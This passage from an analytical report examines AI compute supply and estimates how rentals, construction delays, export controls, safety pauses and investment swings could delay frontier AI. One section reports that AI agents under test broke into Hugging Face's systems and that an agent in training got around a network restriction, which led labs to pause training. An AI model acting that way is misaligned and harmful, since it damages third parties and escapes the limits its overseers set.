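Musk wrote that he was content to lease out Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved training to the newer Colossus 2, as quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site's mix of chip types also made it a poor place to train a large model, though it works well enough for inference. IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which has absorbed Musk's AI company, told investors it had kept enough capacity for its own training and inference. If so, the deal not only moved compute from one frontier developer to another but also put to full use machines that their owner was using badly.

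It is unclear how much extra, if anything, Anthropic paid for the speed. The first contract cost $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower initial rate. That fee covered Colossus 1, with 300,000 H100-equivalents, and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. Counting only Colossus 1, running around the clock, the price is about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the market rate for an H100 that summer. If the part of Colossus 2 was as large as Colossus 1, the price falls to about $2.85 and the premium disappears. Epoch AI thought in May that Anthropic might be paying a large premium, and the contract has a short notice period, which providers usually charge extra for.

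Anthropic rented a data center faster than anyone could have built one. The larger alternatives to the hyperscalers' clouds took much longer to arrange, as the table shows.

| Supplier and customer | Size | Announced | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI for Anthropic | over 0.3 GW | May 2026 | at once |
| Fluidstack's partners and Broadcom for Anthropic | over 1 GW | November 2025 | first machines by August 2026, most by summer 2027 |
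| Oracle for OpenAI at Abilene | two buildings at first | January 2025 | by March 2026, with work under way before the announcement |
| SB Energy for OpenAI in Ohio | 0.8 GW at first, then up to 10 GW | August 2026 | from 2028 |

The Fluidstack project best shows what it takes to assemble compute without renting it from a hyperscaler's cloud. Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, is leasing five sites for Anthropic from several developers, whose project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build them. According to Epoch AI, a separate company borrowed up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan, so lenders were willing to finance a young company's compute well before the company could have paid for it.

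Investors wanted guarantees for most of the debt. Google backs Fluidstack's rent, and Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the equipment debt. Investors lent $24 billion of the guaranteed debt at 5.75 percent but asked 8.5 percent for the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. If the guarantee accounts for the whole difference, it saves about $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's effect, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Anthropic got around the hyperscalers' data centers but still relied on Google, itself a hyperscaler, for chip design and credit, so the project would have been harder to copy if Google had been among the companies holding back.

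### Late buildings and old chips

Microsoft also rents compute, mostly from smaller cloud companies known as neoclouds, and in autumn 2026 some of it arrived late. Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to September fell about $5 billion short of its own target, which Hood blamed on the delays, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*. She expects the capacity to arrive in the half of the financial year that begins in January, Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports.

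Microsoft did not name the suppliers, but the research firm Aterio used satellite images to look for them. Business Insider published the work, which ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) relays. One of four buildings that the neocloud IREN is building for Microsoft in Texas had no backup generators or cooling equipment on 21 October. In New Jersey, about 140 megawatts of capacity that a developer is building for Nebius may slip into 2027, after trouble getting permits first for generators and then for fuel cells. The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* reports that IREN blamed part of its delay on network design changes Microsoft had requested. IREN told investors that these changes pushed its target from the end of the year to January and possibly late February.

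These delays are a few months long and lowered Microsoft's forecast for the calendar year by only about 3 percent, while Azure kept growing. We can't tell from this how the delays affected frontier AI, because Azure's revenue comes from all kinds of customers and Microsoft has not said who was going to use the late machines.

ServerNews reports that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due in 2026 may slip to 2027 or later, partly because of a lack of power. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by midyear, builders had started only half of the sites planned to open by the end of the year. Oracle has also had difficulties in Wisconsin and New Mexico.

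The fixed-supply objection is strongest when chips are the main bottleneck, so missing generators and permits weaken it. The delays also weaken the replacement objection, because developers would depend more on neoclouds if the hyperscalers built less, and the neoclouds are struggling to finish the buildings they have already sold to a hyperscaler.

Microsoft has meanwhile been giving up compute elsewhere. Infobae's *Microsoft deja de utilizar servidores de Oracle* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Microsoft declined to renew a 2023 deal to rent Nvidia chips from Oracle and switched the servers off over several months because the chips no longer met its specifications. Microsoft had used the servers for Bing's AI features. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft was reviewing more than $80 billion of commitments to rent from other cloud companies, and that its managers were unhappy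 about costs and delays. Microsoft turned down a larger deal with Nscale in Texas a few weeks after withdrawing from one of Nscale's British sites.

Microsoft's decision to give up Oracle servers is consistent with a shortage, because Microsoft wanted newer chips and other customers were ready to take old ones. Exame reports that Oracle told investors in September that it had renewed or re-let all the chips whose contracts expired that quarter, at prices 20 percent higher, and that most of them were at least four years old. Oracle's chips were in use about 97.9 percent of the time, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft verso l'addio a Oracle*. Oracle has an incentive to present its old chips in the best light, and it did not say what happened to the servers Microsoft left, but the higher rents fit the other price evidence.

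### Chips denied to China

The US government imposed the longest interruption. Since October 2022, its export controls have barred Nvidia's best AI chips from China, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Chinese developers therefore come closest to being a group that policy has kept short of compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

Some Chinese developers say that having less compute has held them back. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted massive compute to next-generation research while his own team spent most of its compute on meeting customer demand. Anthropic, by contrast,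 rationed customers and kept its research going, possibly because it had investors' money and high-paying business customers, whereas Qwen gave most of its models away.

Chinese developers also have an interest in blaming a lack of chips, since this excuses their lag and adds pressure to lift export controls. The lag is short. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, though Epoch AI found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

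That lag is shorter than it would be if Chinese developers were really denied compute, partly because they can train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three and favors tighter controls, and its figures come from its own investigation. But if they are even roughly right, the Chinese models were built partly with Anthropic's compute.

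Smuggled chips also get past the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have equaled more than a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of that year.

Chinese rental prices support the same conclusion. The United States has not let Nvidia sell its H100 chip in China, but the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting firm, regularly publishes rental quotes for it there. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that in October 2026 a provider in eastern China offered 128 H100 machines on a five-year lease at 14.58 yuan, or about $2, per chip-hour. That is no more than Americans were paying, although a five-year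 lease should cost less per hour than a short one. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that Chinese prices for existing Nvidia chips also rose in September.

At eight chips a machine, the October offer comes to 1,024 chips, about a hundredth of the number OpenAI used to train Astra. The Chinese market may supply plenty of chips for small experiments or serving models, but no cluster large enough for a frontier run. The controls seem to restrict the largest runs more than the total stock of compute.

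Chinese developers also have less money than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably use less compute even without the controls, and some of the lag attributed to the controls comes from their smaller budgets. Because distillation and smuggling shorten the lag and smaller budgets lengthen it, the four months can't be taken as the effect of losing access to chips.

### Training stopped on purpose

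In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

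OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction. This time it paused all its other training, testing and tool-using inference with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it, too, had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

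In all of these cases, the companies had the machines and chose not to use them for the work in question. More data centers would not have sped up that work, because the developers lacked a way to keep their agents under control. Compute is one of several limits on developers, and whichever they reach first holds them back. For most of 2026 that was compute, but for some weeks in August and September it was safety.

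The pauses delayed developers by less than their full length, because suppliers kept delivering and developers resumed work with more machines. OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold in 2025, or 5 to 6 percent every two weeks. At that pace, it would have had noticeably more machines at the end of its first pause than at the start. The pauses also came too late to affect Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, so any delay should show up in later models.

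When OpenAI halted its training, the rest of the field kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that same month, and thezvi judged it clearly the best model available. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus, which treats pacing as something the whole industry would have to do, that Anthropic will not slow down alone. In the contest model, a developer that stops while its rivals continue loses its chance at the prize, so a company has good reason to keep its pauses short.

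Construction continued. Liu (2026) reported in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that chip-industry sources expected demand to keep rising after Amodei called in September for slower frontier development, though chip sellers would be expected to think so. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 22 percent from the second quarter to the third, by Fitzgerald's count. That is weak evidence, because the companies had ordered most of that equipment before the pauses. Their plans are better evidence. In late October, after OpenAI's second pause, Amazon and Alphabet still planned large increases for 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars that year unless the industry slows down.

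Rents did not fall either. The price of an H200 was still rising in October, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, so any capacity the pauses freed was either too small or reused too quickly to bring rents down.

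## Projections: how much a smaller buildout would delay frontier AI

Suppose compute is what limits a developer and its compute grows g times a year. A smaller buildout then removes a share s of that compute, after counting whatever other suppliers replace. The developer reaches any given amount of compute later than it otherwise would, by

delay in years = ln(1/(1−s)) / ln g.

The delay is the time a developer needs to grow back the compute it lost. If its compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that loses half needs six months to return to its previous level, and one that loses a fifth needs about two months. OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year on average in 2024 and 2025.

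If the hyperscalers supplied 80 percent of a developer's compute and withdrew all of it, and other suppliers replaced half, the developer would lose 40 percent of its compute and be delayed by about four and a half months. The 80 percent is an assumption, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much of its working compute comes from each supplier.

| Net share of compute lost | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 3× a year | Compute grows 4× a year and methods improve 3× a year regardless |
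|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 months | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 40% | 4.4 months | 5.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 7.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 80% | 13.9 months | 17.6 months | 7.8 months |

The last column assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, no matter how little compute the developer has. Better methods then make up for some of the missing compute, so the delay is shorter. The bottom row shows what would happen if all four hyperscalers withdrew and nobody replaced them.

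A lasting slowdown in compute growth causes a delay that gets longer over time. If a developer's compute grows threefold a year instead of fourfold, a sixteenfold increase takes about 2.5 years instead of 2, and a 256-fold increase takes about 5 years instead of 4. Hyperscalers would cause this kind of delay by raising their budgets more slowly each year, but the delay would stay fixed if they always built a fifth less than planned.

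*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on its time-horizon measure, makes the same point about forecasts. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that rate, models would reach month-long tasks after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's horizon had been half as long, they would get there only one doubling later, or about seven months. If each doubling took 50% longer, they would get there 2.4 years later.

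### What the formula leaves out

A developer with less compute can choose which uses to cut. In the 2026 shortage, Anthropic limited customers' access while its research spending grew, so the shortage may have had little effect on its next models. But customer revenue pays for future compute, and a developer that turned customers away for long would have less to spend on research a year or two later.

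The formula also treats scattered chips as equal to one large cluster. It assumes that compute limits progress, which was not true of OpenAI in the weeks when it stopped training for safety reasons.

The projection covers one developer, while the frontier is the best model anyone has. If only OpenAI lost compute, Anthropic might release an equally capable model on the original date. The delay applies to the whole frontier only if all the leading developers lose compute, as they would if all four hyperscalers built less.

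The formula gives the delay in reaching a given amount of compute. To turn that into a delay in capability, we need to know how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the most direct published estimate. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithmic efficiency improves only through compute spent on experiments. From these assumptions they derive

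growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute,

where growth means growth on a logarithmic scale. Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the methods stay the same. The ratio λ/β is the percentage by which methods eventually improve when experiment compute rises by 1 percent. If compute's growth rate halves, so does the horizon's.

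The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if methods don't improve. If experiment compute also rises tenfold and methods improve as a result, the horizon becomes about 7.7 times as long.

The researchers tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same methods at several sizes. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, with similar slopes for both families. A single shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after they adjusted for mismatches between a model's size and its training data. The Llama models, for example, had all trained on the same text regardless of size. The line flattened somewhat at the largest sizes, and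 the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. The projection has compute growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterward. AI models would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If the models must succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers reach the easier ones before compute growth slows.

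These delays are much longer than those in the table because they come from a lasting slowdown. For a one-time loss of compute, the model eventually gives the same delay as the simple formula. Losing half of all research compute also slows the search for better methods, so the developer falls further behind in capability. But in this model, compute growth also drives the improvement in methods, so the developer makes up the larger loss proportionally faster.

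The most important assumption is that only compute improves algorithms. It rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only until such a process begins. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. But Whitfill and colleagues did not model AI agents that greatly multiply the research staff.

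Their results also depend on the shape of the curve at large scale. When they let the returns to compute shrink, as the flattening suggests could happen, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

The calendar dates already look too late, since METR has found that time horizons grew faster after 2024 than over the whole period from 2019. Faster growth would also shorten the delays, because models would pass more of the milestones before compute slowed. METR's researchers expected a milder effect in 2025. They thought compute limits would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

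### When AI does the research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether AI progress could speed up by itself while staff and chips stay constant ("self-sustaining acceleration"). More capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which lead to more capable AI. Progress accelerates if each round of improvement produces a larger one.

The loop sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research effort, which the paper sets at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. The second is capability's response to better algorithms, about 6.5 points on the Epoch index each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold. The third is how much one more index point raises research productivity, which therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

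Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had not shown a clear gain from AI, and Claude had risen 16 index points since then, so each point added about 9 percent, compounded. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate and concludes that the loop in which AI speeds up AI development is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

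The 15 percent threshold may be too low. The 6.5 figure comes from comparing models of different sizes, and the larger models were probably also newer, with better methods. It implies about 15 index points per tenfold increase in compute, whereas comparing LLaMA models trained by the same method gave about 9. At 9 points per tenfold increase, the threshold would be about 26 percent, nearly three times the estimated 9 percent.

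The paper's basic model holds compute constant, so it doesn't estimate the delay in months, but it does give a reason the delay might change over time. Below the threshold, progress slows if the chip supply stops growing, and a smaller buildout causes about as much delay as the earlier calculations suggest. Above it, developers could keep accelerating for a while with the chips they have, but a developer with less compute would reach the threshold later. The loop would also weaken if research labor cannot replace experiment compute, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates don't settle whether it can.

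The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), starts from the trend in METR's time horizons. In the model, the trend slows if chip production, investment or energy limits compute, and speeds up as AI takes over more research. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In most runs, better software contributes more than half of the progress toward AI that matches human experts.

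That result suggests a smaller effect of compute than in Whitfill and colleagues' model, but part of the software progress comes from experiments, which also need compute. In the AI Futures model, once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding speed matter less and less because the developer runs short of chips for experiments. Progress then depends mostly on how quickly AI improves at choosing which experiments to run. In some runs of the model, it improves fast enough for progress to accelerate without more chips, while in others the acceleration fades and developers need more compute to go further.

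One of the forecasters also thinks that developers with abundant AI labor could turn to research that needs fewer chips, a possibility the model leaves out. If he is right, a compute shortage would delay frontier AI less than the model implies, but he doesn't estimate how much less.

### The limit on developers' share of world compute

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI argues that they can do this for only a few more years. In its illustration, the two together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share grows by a third each year.

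| Years from now | OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

After that, they cannot grow much faster than the world's total computing power. For them to keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with chips getting cheaper per operation. Epoch AI expects the industry to spend perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so it thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly sped up the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic would reach this limit sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grew as quickly as they do.

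A smaller buildout may therefore delay frontier AI little at first and much more later. Suppose it lowers the growth of world compute from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their compute until they hold 80 percent of the world's total. They reach that share after about three years, instead of 4.8 in the original illustration. Up to that point they buy as much compute as before, which leaves less for everyone else. After that their compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, so they reach the amount they would have had at 4.8 years almost a year late.

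The projected delay is zero for the first three years, which is the strongest support for the replacement objection. But that result assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic can always outbid other users for chips, and many of those users' chips are not for rent. The slower buildout would probably affect the two developers earlier, through higher prices.

Epoch AI expects progress to continue after companies can no longer increase their spending. Even with constant spending, companies would add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could train new models on the machines they have. The developers' revenue also suggests a limit on growth at about the same time. Epoch AI calculated in August that if this revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either its growth slows before then or AI changes the whole economy.

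### A collapse in investment

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* found that compute could keep growing at its present rate until 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons that it might not.

Installed chips keep working when spending falls, so a crash slows the growth of compute without reversing it, at least for the several years that chips last. The table starts from the end of a year in which the world's compute tripled. It assumes that no chips wear out and that a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year, as Epoch AI estimates. In the first row, spending grows 70 percent a year, close to the hyperscalers' recent pace.

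| Spending on AI chips and data centers | World compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 2.5× | 5.7× | 12.9× | – |
| Stays constant | 1.9× | 3.0× | 4.5× | about 16 months |
| Halves, then stays constant | 1.4× | 2.0× | 2.7× | about 23 months |

Even if spending halved, the world's compute would double in two years. But by the end of the third year, the delay would be nearly two years and still growing.

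How much of this delay would reach frontier AI depends on who lost funding. In a crash, banks and small AI companies might give up their chips, chip rents would fall, and a developer with cash could buy a larger share of the available compute. Anthropic might lose little, because it has a large cash reserve and enough revenue to pay for its research compute. A developer that still relied on investors would be in a much weaker position. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that most developers' budgets have come more from investors' expectations than from current revenue. If those expectations collapsed, developers could lose their funding just as their suppliers stopped building.

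A bust might delay AI less if it left useful infrastructure behind. In Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*, John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, describes "useful bubbles," such as the nineteenth-century railroads and the dot-com boom, in which investors lose money but society gets the infrastructure early. The comparison is weaker for AI because most of the money goes to chips and servers, which last about six years. Buildings and power connections would survive a long slump, but the machines inside would need replacing.

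### Fund managers and other forecasters

In November 2026, 52 percent of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The survey covered 169 managers overseeing $461 billion, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. A record 38 percent thought companies were investing too much. 聯合新聞網's *美銀美林：基金經理人科技股配置寫20年最大降幅* reports that only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more, and that the share expecting a cut had risen from 30 percent in October.

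The question covered a single company and a cut of any size, so it is weak evidence about the total buildout. A company can also miss a spending target without changing its plans, as Microsoft did in the July–September quarter because of late deliveries. The one-month jump also followed a fall in technology shares, and the companies' plans had hardly changed. Alphabet said in late October that it expected to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

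Other forecasts for 2027 differ widely. In July, UBS expected spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to grow 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028, 聯合新聞網 reported. Goldman Sachs expected the hyperscalers' spending to grow 58 percent in 2027, to about $1.4 trillion, according to finanzen.net's *Tech-Aktien*. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies argued in November that rising borrowing costs could end the boom early, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* His evidence includes the higher interest that investors now demand on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

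Past spending forecasts have mostly been too low. Analysts have raised their initial estimates of 2027 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle by an average of 183 percent, according to Mint, compared with an average revision of 33 percent over the past decade. Their estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. This record is a reason to doubt predictions of an early slowdown, but it covers only a boom, and analysts could also fail to foresee a downturn.

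Customers were more optimistic. None of the 180 technology executives whom PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets. But they answered before share prices fell in the autumn, and they work for large American companies in general. OpenAI's and Anthropic's orders matter more to the hyperscalers' plans than any of those companies' orders.

If a hyperscaler announced a cut, the delay to frontier AI would probably be short. A developer that quadruples its compute in a year receives three-quarters of its year-end machines during that year. If a fifth of those machines never arrived, it would end the year with 15 percent less compute than planned and be about six weeks behind. The delay would be longer only if the cuts continued for several years or most hyperscalers made them at the same time.
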